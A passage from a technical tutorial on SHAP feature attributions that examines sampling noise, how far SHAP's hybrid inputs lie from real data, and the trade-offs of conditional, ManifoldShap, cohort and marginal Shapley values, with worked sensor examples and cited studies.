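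Two software behaviours complicate the comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that setting a seed did not control which coalitions KernelSHAP sampled. Also, since version 0.47, KernelExplainer by default gives non-zero attributions to at most ten features. If a model has more than ten, a feature near the cut-off can get a non-zero attribution in one run and zero in the next. Raising the limit to the total number of features removes this effect.

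The background rows need to stay fixed because resampling them adds noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* explained a neural network's predictions on a credit dataset five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows. The leading feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, the same feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

Kelodjou and colleagues removed the noise from coalition sampling by choosing coalitions in complete layers. The first layer contains every coalition that keeps or omits exactly one feature, the second every coalition that keeps or omits exactly two, and so on. For the 13 Boston features, one, two and three complete layers need 26, 182 and 754 coalitions, and every run at those sizes gave the same result.

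A repeatable result can still be inaccurate. When Kelodjou and colleagues used only the first layer, the results for the Boston data were very close to the exact SHAP values. But for one model of the bean data, the average $R^2$ against the exact values was −0.07, slightly worse than giving every feature the same attribution.

Standard errors also measure the noise. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) shows that the variance of an unbiased version of the estimator is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions, so four times as many coalitions halve the standard deviation. It proposes stopping the sampling when the largest standard deviation is a small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. The *kernelshap* package uses this rule with a default of 0.5%, and reports the standard errors and whether each row converged. *shapr* estimates the standard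 deviations by resampling the coalitions, and adds coalitions until the standard deviations are small enough.

Extrapolation makes this stopping rule more lenient because it widens the gap. Suppose the temperature model had enough extra features to require sampling, all with small attributions. The gap would still be about 402, so under the 1% rule the software would report convergence with a standard deviation of 4, even though the sensors' attributions together explain a difference of only 2.

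More sampling also can't remove the variation that comes from training the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them, meaning that retraining with a different random seed could change which feature was most important. Explaining a single fitted model repeatedly would not reveal this instability.

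## Measuring how far the evaluated inputs lie from the data

The clipped temperature model passes every check on its predictions, but checking the hybrid rows reveals the extrapolation, because clipping changes only the output. The user measures how well each saved hybrid row fits the real data, without using its prediction.

### Rules that real rows must obey

The simplest check counts how many written rules a row breaks. For example, region columns must add up to 1, systolic pressure must exceed diastolic pressure, and a computed column must match its formula. A row is impossible if it breaks even one rule that holds by definition. A formula such as body mass index needs a tolerance for rounding, which the user can set to the largest deviation from the formula among real rows.

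Database researchers call such rules *denial constraints*, because each one forbids certain combinations of values. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) applies them to counterfactual explanations, which change a few features of a row until the model's decision flips. The changed rows are artificial, like SHAP's hybrids, so the same rules can test both. Some rules concern a single row. For example, nobody under 17 has a doctorate, and no home in Manhattan has ten or more bedrooms. Others compare two rows, such as the rule that two taxpayers in the same state who both have children must have the same child exemption. To test a hybrid row against a two-row rule, a program pairs it with each real row in turn.

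Programs can also search a dataset for rules that all its rows obey. One search found 2,566 rules in a census dataset with 39 columns. Rules found this way are less reliable, because some hold only by chance. In the New York housing data, one such rule is that of two homes of the same type, the one with more bedrooms and more bathrooms cannot be smaller. The data include a 704-square-foot condo with three bedrooms and two bathrooms, so any larger condo with one bedroom and one bathroom breaks the rule, although many such condos exist. Before relying on such a rule, a user should count how many held-out real rows break it.

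In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) check SHAP's hybrid rows directly against rules. Most of these rules are functional dependencies, in which one or two columns determine another. For example, if age determines life stage, a 35-year-old cannot be in the "older" group. They searched for such rules in nine datasets and counted the coalitions that broke at least one. The table gives the KernelSHAP results for eight of the datasets, leaving out a synthetic one.

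| Dataset | Features | Dependencies | Coalitions that break one |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW-CSE | 7 | 6 | 6% |
| German Credit | 20 | 6 | 19% |
| Amazon Employee Access | 9 | 4 | 56% |
| MovieLens 20M | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| SpeedDating | 121 | 58 | 89% |
| Churn Modelling | 11 | 45 | 90% |
| Churn | 20 | 29 | 96% |
| TPC-H | 22 | 426 | 99% |

These figures depend on the rules as well as on SHAP. Lee and colleagues warn that a search of a small dataset misses rules with rare exceptions and can find false ones. For example, two columns with many different values can appear to determine a third only because no pair of values occurs twice.

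Adding rules about individual identity raised the German Credit figure from 19% to between 72% and 77%. Under these rules, if the kept features match only one applicant in the data, the remaining features must match that applicant too. A real new applicant could easily break such a rule, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the inputs are impossible.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a similar test, checking whether four families of explanation methods stay within declared rules for network traffic features.

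### Scores for rows that break no rule

A row describing a 30-year-old with a blood pressure of 180 over 65 breaks no rule but is very unusual. Anomaly detectors score how unusual such a row is. Most are trained only on real rows, and those that use distances need numeric features on a common scale.

- *Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from a row to its closest real row, or to its $k$-th closest, which is less sensitive to a single odd row.
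- *Local outlier factor* compares how tightly real rows surround a row with how tightly they surround its neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a score of 3 means that the row's surroundings are roughly three times as sparse as its neighbours'.
- *Isolation forest* cuts the data at random values of random features until each row is alone. Unusual rows need fewer cuts, and the score rises as the average number of cuts falls.
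- *Density estimates* measure how common rows like this one are. A kernel density estimate places a small smooth bump on every real row and adds up the bumps at the point of interest. A low total means an unusual row.
- *A classifier* learns from both real and hybrid rows, and its score is the estimated probability that a row is real. The hybrids should come from many explained rows. If they all came from one, the classifier could recognise them by that row's values without learning any relation between features.

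None of these scores has a natural cut-off, so the user sets one with real rows that the detector has not seen. In Python's scikit-learn library, the code for the local outlier factor is:

```python
det = LocalOutlierFactor(novelty=True).fit(train)
real = -det.score_samples(heldout)
hybrid = -det.score_samples(hybrids)
flagged = hybrid > np.quantile(real, 0.95)
```

This flags every hybrid row that scores higher than 95% of the held-out real rows. The same check works with an isolation forest or a kernel density estimate in place of the first line.

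A p-value expresses the same comparison for a single row. If $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of the held-out rows and higher scores are more unusual, a row with score $s$ has

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this formula with an isolation forest to judge whole datasets, but the formula works equally well for single rows. With 999 held-out rows, a hybrid that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.001. Flagging every row with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of new real rows on average, if they come from the same source as the held-out rows. The formula does not guarantee how many unrealistic rows will be flagged.

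Detectors also flag some real rows, so the flag rate for hybrids should be compared with the rate for real rows. In *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, Ali (2026) set five detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on a census dataset, and they flagged between 4.4% and 7.9% of the real test rows used as a baseline. The baseline included only rows with a favourable outcome, which may explain why the rates were not closer to 5%. Flagging every row that any of several detectors flags raises the false-alarm rate, which can reach 15% with three detectors set to 5% each.

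### The drift between real and hybrid rows

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, use a classifier to measure how far the hybrid rows, taken together, differ from the data, which they call distribution drift. To build each hybrid, they draw a coalition size uniformly from 0 to $M-1$, then a random coalition of that size. They keep the coalition's values from one real row and use a filling rule for the rest.

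Two numbers summarize the classifier's scores. The first is the share of hybrids that score below 0.3. The second is the total variation distance between the score histograms of real and hybrid rows, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their bar heights. It is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Zhao and colleagues measured both for four filling rules, using hourly bike-rental records and census data.

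| Source of the absent values | Bike: score below 0.3 | Bike: distance | Census: score below 0.3 | Census: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one background row (marginal) | 54% | 0.58 | 45% | 0.52 |
| a fixed reference row | 67% | 0.70 | 76% | 0.80 |
| a different row for each feature | 76% | 0.77 | 69% | 0.73 |
| uniform random values | 87% | 0.87 | 90% | 0.90 |

The marginal rule had the least drift, but its drift was still large. With equal numbers of real and hybrid rows, a distance of 0.58 means that the best possible guess from the score would correctly identify a row as real or hybrid 79% of the time. The scores of training and test rows overlapped, so the classifier wasn't merely detecting unfamiliar data.

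Splitting up one pair of near-duplicate features cannot account for all the low scores. Two of the 11 features in the bike data, temperature and "feels-like" temperature, have a correlation of 0.99. The sampling scheme takes any given pair of features from different rows in about 36% of hybrids. Since 54% of hybrids scored below 0.3, at least 17% of all hybrids scored that low with both temperatures taken from the same row.

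These percentages are better evidence of how often SHAP uses unusual rows than of how many hybrids were impossible. Zhao and colleagues define an out-of-distribution row as one with zero probability, but their classifier, trained on real rows and uniform random values, estimates only how common a row is in the first group compared with the second. If the two groups were the same size, an ideal classifier would score a row below 0.3 when it is more than 2.3 times as common in the artificial group. Some real rows in sparse regions would also meet that condition. A threshold based on held-out real rows would make the percentages easier to interpret.

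In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues tested whether hybrids become more realistic when background rows near the explained row get more weight. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model to separate real rows from hybrids on four datasets. As they narrowed the neighbourhood, the classifiers became less accurate, until they could no longer tell the two apart. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues conclude that more of the evaluations then lie near the data, assuming the classifiers can detect the data's true shape. When an exact rule links two features, a closer background row makes the mismatch between them smaller but doesn't remove it, so a classifier can miss a hybrid that still breaks the rule.

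Real and altered inputs can also be compared without a classifier. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses maximum mean discrepancy, which is small when the two groups have similar averages across many functions of the features. It also uses a kernel density estimate to find individual altered inputs in sparse regions.

### How much flagged rows affect an attribution

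For the two sensors, the gap $|x_1-x_2|$ is a suitable score. It is 0 in every real row and 1, 2 or 3 in the hybrids, so any threshold between 0 and 1 flags all six hybrids. SHAP evaluates the clipped model on the same rows, so the check flags the same hybrids for that model.

A general-purpose detector needs enough data to find the same problem. Neighbouring rows among the three background rows and the explained row are about 1.41 apart, while the hybrid (2, 1) is only 1 away from (2, 2). Nearest-neighbour distance would not flag the hybrid, because it is closer to a real row than the real rows are to one another. With thousands of readings spread along the line $x_1=x_2$, real rows would be very close together, and the same hybrid would stand out because it is about 0.71 from the nearest one.

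SHAP gives flagged rows different weights, so counting them doesn't show how much they affect the attributions. Let $a_j(S)$ be the change in $\phi_j$ when the value of coalition $S$ rises by 1. It equals $1/\bigl(|S|\binom{M}{|S|}\bigr)$ if $S$ contains $j$ and $-1/\bigl((M-|S|)\binom{M}{|S|}\bigr)$ if it doesn't. When SHAP evaluates every coalition on $K$ background rows, the input $h_{S,k}$, built from coalition $S$ and background row $k$, has weight $a_j(S)/K$ in $\phi_j$.

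The contribution of the flagged rows to $\phi_j$ is then

$$D_j=\frac1K\sum_{\text{flagged }S,k}a_j(S)\,\bigl(f(h_{S,k})-\phi_0\bigr).$$

$D_j$ is how much the attribution would change if the base value replaced every flagged prediction. Subtracting the base value ensures that adding a constant to the model's output, which doesn't change the attributions, doesn't change $D_j$ either. The table shows the result for the three temperature models.

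| Model | $x_1$: real rows | $x_1$: flagged rows | $x_2$: real rows | $x_2$: flagged rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=x_1+100(x_1-x_2)$ | 1 | 201 | 1 | −201 |
| $f$, clipped | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| $g=x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each attribution is the sum of its two parts, such as 1 + 201 = 202. The real rows contribute the same amount in all three models, so all differences between the explanations come from the flagged rows. The flagged rows have the same total weight in each model, and only their predictions differ.

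The model $g$ gets as many flags as the other two, even though it ignores $x_2$ and so makes the same prediction for the impossible row (2, −1) as for the real row (2, 2). A user can avoid this kind of false alarm by computing the distance only from features the model uses. In other cases, a prediction can be accurate even though the input is far from the data, as with the linear regression in Hooker and Mentch's simulation.

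Lee and colleagues show in a controlled test that how far inputs lie from the data is different from how much they affect the attributions. Their model predicts 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, but adds a term that depends on life stage when age and life stage contradict each other. They multiplied this term by $\delta$ and increased $\delta$ from 0 to 10. Age and life stage contradicted each other in 31.8% of KernelSHAP's coalitions at every value of $\delta$, but life stage became the top-ranked feature for more people as $\delta$ increased. At $\delta=0$ the model ignores life stage, so its attribution is zero despite the contradictory coalitions.

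In the Churn Modelling data, about 90% of coalitions broke a rule. When Lee and colleagues changed the calculation to respect the functional dependencies, the three most important features changed less, on average, than in their benchmark for random variation. In TPC-H, where nearly every coalition broke a rule, the top three changed more than in the benchmark.

Another option is to compare each hybrid's prediction with the predictions for nearby real rows. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) does this with nearest neighbours to detect models that behave differently when they are being explained. Its score measures how normal the model's output is for a given input. For regression models, the method first sorts the outputs into bins. Real rows near (2, −1) have predictions of about 0.5, so a prediction of 302 from $f$ is clearly abnormal. The clipped model and $g$ both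 predict 2 there, so the test cannot distinguish them on this row.

### Where the scores fail

Unrelated features can make a broken relation between other features harder to detect. Suppose the sensor data also had 50 unrelated features, each with a standard normal distribution. Across those features, the squared distance between two random rows averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A gap of 3 between the sensors adds only 4.5 to the squared distance from the best-matching point on the line, which is hard to detect against that variation. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues warn that ordinary distances can mislead when there are many features, and suggest using distances learned by a random forest instead. Another option is to score small groups of related features separately.

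Categories cause a different problem, because a change of neighbourhood and a change in floor area have no natural common scale. Asael and colleagues count each changed category as 1 and divide each numeric change by that feature's typical deviation from its median. In their four-row example, moving to another neighbourhood counts as much as adding 608.5 square feet. A different scale would change which rows are closest.

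Region columns coded as 0 and 1 can make an impossible row look close to the data. If all other features are the same, the row (1, 1, 0), which belongs to two regions, is at distance 1 from each of the real rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Those two real rows are 1.41 apart.

A row can lie close to the data and still break the rules. Asael and colleagues tested four counterfactual methods that aim for plausible results, including two that learn a model of the data distribution. Every counterfactual they examined broke at least one of the six rules, and the averages ranged from 3.5 to 4.1 broken rules. The test covered only ten people, and some of the rules may have been too strict. Still, it makes sense to check the rules first, because an exact rule can catch small contradictions that would barely affect a distance or density score.

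Detectors can also disagree. Ali applied the same five detectors to counterfactuals for a credit dataset, again with each set to a 5% false-alarm rate. On counterfactuals from an unrestricted search, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the real rows) flagged 16%, nearest-neighbour distance 42%, local outlier factor 47%, a density model 56% and an isolation forest 83%. The last figure is doubtful, because the isolation forest also flagged 33% of the counterfactuals from a search that was supposed to exclude any row this detector flags. Even without it, the share flagged ranges from 16% to 56%.

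Mase and colleagues point out that no method can reliably locate the edge of the support. One reason is that a limited sample can miss regions where data do occur. If none of $n$ independent rows falls in a region chosen beforehand, the 95% upper confidence bound on that region's probability is about $3/n$. For the 506 Boston tracts, the bound is about 0.6%, so a kind of tract that makes up one in 170 could be missing from the data by chance.

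Choosing a different threshold does not solve this problem. A 5% threshold treats some real rows as outside the data by design, while a lower one lets more unrealistic hybrids through. A user can recalculate $D_j$ with thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%. If $D_j$ barely changes, the exact threshold matters little for that attribution. For the two sensors, every threshold on the gap between 0 and 1 gives the same $D_j$. If $D_j$ changes a lot, the attribution depends on borderline rows, and someone who knows the subject has to judge whether they are realistic.

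## Shapley values computed on realistic inputs, and what they give up

Flagging unrealistic rows can show that an explanation is doubtful, but it doesn't provide a better one. Three methods avoid such rows. Conditional Shapley values fill in absent features with values that fit the kept ones. ManifoldShap discards hybrid rows that fall too far from the data, and cohort Shapley averages predictions only over observed rows. Each method changes what an attribution means, and researchers disagree about whether the change is worth it.

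For the two temperature sensors, conditional values take only a few lines. The sensors always agree, so if the first reads 2, the second must also read 2, and the only input left to average over is (2, 2). Both $f=x_1+100(x_1-x_2)$ and $g=x_1$ predict 2 there. Keeping only the second sensor leads to the same input. The coalition values are therefore 0, 2, 2 and 2 for either model, which gives

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=1.$$

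The marginal attributions were 202 and −200 for $f$, and 2 and 0 for $g$. We could calculate the conditional averages only because we know that the sensors agree. None of the three background rows has a reading of 2, so a program that looked for matching rows would have found nothing to average. With real data, the conditional averages have to be estimated.

### Estimating conditional averages

One way is to draw samples. For each coalition, the software goes through four steps:

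1. Keep the explained row's values for the features in the coalition.
2. Draw values for the absent features from an estimate of their distribution given the kept ones.
3. Run the model on the completed row.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the predictions.

The simplest estimate assumes that the features are jointly normal. Take two standardised sensors with a correlation of 0.99 instead of exact duplicates. If the first reads 2, the second has a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.14, whereas the marginal rule draws it with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the resulting attributions for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and correlation $\rho$:

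$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1).$$

For the row (2, 2), the formula gives 3.01 and −1.01 for $f$, and 1.01 and 0.99 for $g$. The sensors now differ slightly, so the two models no longer agree on real rows. Their conditional values therefore differ too, but by 2, compared with 200 for the marginal values.

Aas and colleagues proposed an estimate that doesn't assume a normal distribution. As Mase and colleagues describe it, the method weights training rows by their distance from the explained row, with the distance adjusted for correlations between features, and needs a separate scale setting for each coalition. It can still give weight to combinations that nobody has observed. Their mismatches are smaller than under the marginal rule, but they can violate an exact relationship between two columns.

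*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* trains a neural network to generate the missing values. An encoder compresses each complete row into a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds a row from them. A second encoder learns to produce similar numbers from the kept features alone, which the decoder can then turn into a complete row that resembles the data. Mase and colleagues object that this uses one black box to explain another, and that how realistic the generated rows are depends on how good the network is.

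Regression can estimate the conditional average without sampling, because that average is the function of the kept features that predicts the model's output with the smallest mean squared error. A user can run the model on real rows, fit a regression that predicts those outputs from the kept columns only, and apply the regression to the explained row, so the model never receives a hybrid row. This requires one regression per coalition, or 16,382 for 14 features. Alternatively, a single surrogate model can learn all the coalitions together from rows with the absent features masked.

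The same squared error can score any of these methods, since an estimate closer to the true conditional average has a lower expected error. This error cannot reach zero, because the kept features don't fully determine the prediction. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* compares its generator with a surrogate on four datasets, and the surrogate had the lower error on all four. One dataset recorded drug use in ten yes/no columns, so the best achievable error, 0.0436, could be found by counting. The surrogate reached 0.0441, the generator 0.0536, and marginal filling 0.0634. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generator, but it has to be retrained for every model, while one generator can serve all models built on the same data.

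### TabPFN as the regression

Neural networks used to be impractical for fitting thousands of separate regressions because each one takes too long to train. TabPFN doesn't need to be trained for each regression. It takes the kept columns, the model's outputs and the rows to be explained as a single input, and returns estimates for those rows. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tests this against the established methods.

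The first test used simulated data with a known distribution, so the true conditional values could be computed. The data had eight normally distributed features, with correlations between neighbouring features of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The model included nonlinear interactions and was trained on 1,000 rows, and the methods explained its predictions for 250 others. As expected, methods that assumed a normal distribution were the most accurate, but they did notably worse when the data followed a different distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods, and it also beat the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9.

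By default, TabPFN averages eight slightly different runs. Using a single run was almost as accurate and cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds. A more drastic shortcut, giving TabPFN the full table and marking the absent features as missing, produced poor estimates, probably because its pretraining included few tables with whole columns missing.

The second test used real datasets. The table gives the squared error for the independence assumption (the marginal rule) and for one of the TabPFN versions, with eight runs and a separate regression per coalition.

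| Dataset | Features | Average correlation (numeric features) | Independence | TabPFN | TabPFN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numeric features | 7 | 0.89 | 8.68 | 1.14 | 2 minutes |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 0.89 | 9.14 | 1.14 | 4 minutes |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 14 minutes |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 29 minutes |
| Adult (census) | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 3 days |

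TabPFN did best on the first three. On the full abalone data, it beat the previous best method, a generative network, by 3.3% and took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours. On the census data, tree-based regression was slightly more accurate but took 35 days. These times exaggerate TabPFN's speed advantage, because it ran on a graphics processor while the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

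On the wine dataset, TabPFN barely improved on the independence assumption, while a regression with boosted trees reached 0.082, so the paper understates the gap when it describes TabPFN as only slightly worse on the last two datasets. The wine model is a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, and TabPFN fits smooth functions better than stepped ones. A regression of the same general type as the model seems safer.

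On the abalone data, the true conditional averages would have an error no higher than TabPFN's, so at least 7.5 of the 8.68 error comes from the difference between marginal and conditional coalition values. The two therefore typically differ by at least $\sqrt{7.5}$, or about 2.7 in the units of the prediction.

Conditional estimates have their own extrapolation problem. *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (Olsen, 2023) measured errors row by row in a similar simulation with a correlation of 0.5. The rows furthest from the centre of the training data had large errors under every method, even those that correctly assumed a normal distribution. Part of the reason is that rows with extreme predictions have larger attributions, and so larger errors. Unusual rows are often the ones people most want explained. Olsen found that most methods still identified the influential features,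 so a rough ranking is safer to use than the exact numbers.

### ManifoldShap

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a smaller change, called ManifoldShap. In its simplest form, it builds the same hybrid rows as the marginal rule but averages only over those inside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]\approx\frac{\sum_k f(h_{S,k})\,\mathbf{1}[h_{S,k}\in Z]}{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[h_{S,k}\in Z]}.$$

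Here $h_{S,k}$ is the hybrid of the explained row and background row $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The region can be the set of points where the data's density exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. A classifier trained to tell real rows from altered ones can also define it. Someone who already has a detector for hybrid rows can therefore compute ManifoldShap with little extra work.

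The method's main advantage is that predictions outside $Z$ don't affect the attributions. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, their coalition values also differ by at most $\delta$, because each value is an average over points in $Z$. An attribution is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, so it can change by at most $2\delta$. A second result covers models that differ more where data are scarce. If the difference between the models times the density never exceeds $\delta$, the coalition values differ by at most $\delta/\varepsilon$. A lower threshold $\varepsilon$ admits more points and so loosens this bound.

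How much this helps depends on the region. Suppose $Z$ contains all inputs where the two sensors are within 1.5 degrees of each other. Of the three hybrid rows that keep $x_1=2$, only (2, 1) is in $Z$, and $f$ predicts 102 there. Of the three that keep $x_2=2$, only (1, 2) is in $Z$, and $f$ predicts −99 there. The attributions are then 101.5 and −99.5. They are half the size of the marginal ones but still absurd, because $f$ predicts badly whenever the sensors disagree, even slightly.

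For $g$, the same region gives 1.5 and 0.5, so $x_2$ gets credit although $g$ ignores it. A region narrower than one degree would exclude every hybrid row and leave nothing to average. With many more readings and a very narrow region, both models' attributions would approach the conditional values, 1 and 1. A region that covers everything gives the marginal values.

ManifoldShap also requires the explained row to lie inside the region, so it cannot explain a row that the detector rejects. Its attributions add up to the difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction inside $Z$, which may not equal the usual base value.

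In the simulation with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned $x_1$, ManifoldShap gave the unused $x_2$ the larger attribution in 4% of rows, while exact conditional values did so in more than 30%. After the model was changed outside the data, ManifoldShap did so in about 10% of rows and marginal values in more than half.

A harder test used data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and on crime in US communities. The model used only race inside the region $Z$ and only two invented columns, both correlated with race, outside it. Under both the marginal and the conditional rule, an invented column ranked first more often than race. Under ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most rows and an invented column for none. But the test used the same region $Z$ to set where the model changed its behaviour and which inputs ManifoldShap used. In practice, an auditor would have to guess the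 region, and the guarantee covers only changes in the model's behaviour outside that guess.

### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues' method, cohort Shapley, uses no artificial rows. It sets $v(S)$ to the average prediction over all recorded rows that resemble the explained row on every feature in $S$. In their example discussed above, there are three yes/no features, and (1, 1, 0) is the only combination that never occurs. Suppose the model is $x_1-2x_2$ and the explained row is (0, 0, 0).

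| Features kept | Matching rows | Predictions | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all seven | 0, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1, −1 | −3/7 |
| $x_1$ | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (0,1,1) | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,0,0), (1,0,1) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) | 0, −2, 1 | −1/3 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | (0,0,0), (0,0,1) | 0, 0 | 0 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | (0,0,0), (0,1,0) | 0, −2 | −1 |
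| $x_2,x_3$ | (0,0,0), (1,0,0) | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| all | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley formula gives −0.55 for $x_1$, 0.95 for $x_2$ and 0.03 for $x_3$. The model doesn't use $x_3$, but $x_3$ still gets a small attribution because the combination (1, 1, 0) never occurs. Without that combination, the average prediction is −1/3 for the rows with $x_3=0$ and −3/7 for the data as a whole. If all eight combinations occurred equally often, the attribution of $x_3$ would be zero.

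A second model in the example, $x_1x_2(1-x_3)$, predicts 1 for the impossible combination (1, 1, 0) and 0 for everything else. Its predictions are therefore 0 on every real row, and all its cohort attributions are zero. The marginal rule, however, builds (1, 1, 0) by combining the explained row with (1, 1, 1), and so gives $x_3$ an attribution of 1/21 and the other two features −1/42 each.

Cohort Shapley needs only a table of predictions, so it can analyse a company's model that outsiders cannot run. However, the user must define which rows count as "similar". Yes/no features can match exactly, but for a continuous feature the user must choose a tolerance or divide the values into ranges. If the ranges are wide, several rows can match the explained row on every feature. The attributions then add up to the average prediction of those rows, which can differ from the prediction being explained.

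Narrow ranges or many features cause the opposite problem, leaving too few matching rows. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows, the features are independent, and a fifth of the rows match the explained row on each feature. About 16 rows match on four features and about three on five. On six, usually no other row matches. Once only the explained row is left, adding another feature cannot change the average, so the attributions come almost entirely from the first few features in each ordering.

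This method requires a recorded row with a sensor reading of 2, so the explained row has to be added to the three background rows. The average prediction is then 0.5. With exact matching, fixing either sensor at 2 leaves only the row (2, 2), so each sensor gets 0.75 under both $f$ and $g$.

### Credit for features the model never uses

Conditional values and cohort Shapley both give $x_2$ half the credit in $g$, a model that doesn't use it. Janzing and colleagues consider this a clear error, and use nearly the same example, with two yes/no features that are always equal and a model that returns the first. The result doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a player who contributes nothing, because, as they point out, the axiom applies to the value function. Learning $x_2$ changes the conditional average, so $x_2$ isn't a dummy in that game. They object to the result because users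 care about the model.

Kumar and colleagues raise another objection, that a redundant column changes the attributions of the other features. Suppose the courier firm's table also records the height of each climb in metres, at exactly three metres per floor, and the model ignores this column. Under the conditional rule, height carries the same information as floors. For the delivery of three parcels to the fourth floor, the attributions in minutes are:

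| | Parcels | Floors | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the height column | 3 | 5 | – |
| With height, conditional rule | 3.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| With height, marginal rule | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Floors and height together get 4.67 minutes, less than floors got alone, even though the model and the delivery are the same. Parcels gain because they add 4 minutes once the climb is known and only 2 before, and they now come after at least one of the two climb columns in two-thirds of the orders instead of half. Kumar and colleagues note that if one column records a protected attribute and another duplicates it, two fairness auditors can get different numbers for the same model, depending on which columns they include.

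The argument for conditional values also starts from duplicated information. If other columns reveal a person's sex, a model can act on sex without reading the column that records it. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* demonstrates this with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Further training then penalised the network whenever switching the recorded sex changed its output. The retrained network had the same test accuracy and agreed with the original on more than 98.5% of the data, but its average marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks, which is reasonable because the two give almost everyone the same prediction.

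Cohort Shapley can give an attribution to a variable that the model never received. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and does not take race as an input. Among 5,278 Black and White defendants, the attribution to race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one. A marginal explanation would have to give race an attribution of zero.

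But a conditional attribution doesn't show how a difference in predictions arose. If men and women worked different hours on average, sex would receive a conditional attribution even in a model that used only working hours, whether or not hours were a fair basis for the decision. Mase and colleagues cite an analysis that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. A non-zero conditional attribution is good evidence that predictions vary with a feature, but someone still has to find out which inputs produce the difference and whether their use is justified.

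### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues base their case on a distinction between a property of the world and the number typed into a program. The two normally agree, but a user can type in any number. Setting an input by hand breaks its link to the real property, and so to the other inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value set by intervention,

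$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, so on this view the impossible hybrid rows are legitimate experiments on the program.

Rozenfeld extends the argument to criticize conditional values. Suppose sensor 1 drives sensor 2. A causal version of the Shapley value would then add sensor 1 first and give it the full 2 degrees under $g$, and sensor 2 nothing. If sensor 2 drives sensor 1, sensor 2 gets all the credit instead. The conditional attributions, 1 and 1, are the average of these two incompatible attributions. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed.

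The argument succeeds against anyone who reads conditional values as causal effects, but it has less force if those values are taken to measure information. We can infer one thermometer's reading from the other's without assuming that either causes the other. Averaging over the two orders is also part of every Shapley value, so the disagreement is about the value function.

Rozenfeld considers the problems with marginal values practical, because they come from sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and thinks they can often be at least partly remedied. That is plausible for combinations that are merely rare, since more data could improve the predictions there. More data can't help with impossible combinations, which need a different remedy, such as restricting the model's form or removing a duplicate column.

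Causal knowledge could settle some of these cases. One proposal uses only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so a duplicate known to be an effect gets no credit and doesn't change the other attributions. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for such knowledge a serious limitation, while Rozenfeld considers the ability to use it one of the main strengths of Shapley values.

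### The question behind each value

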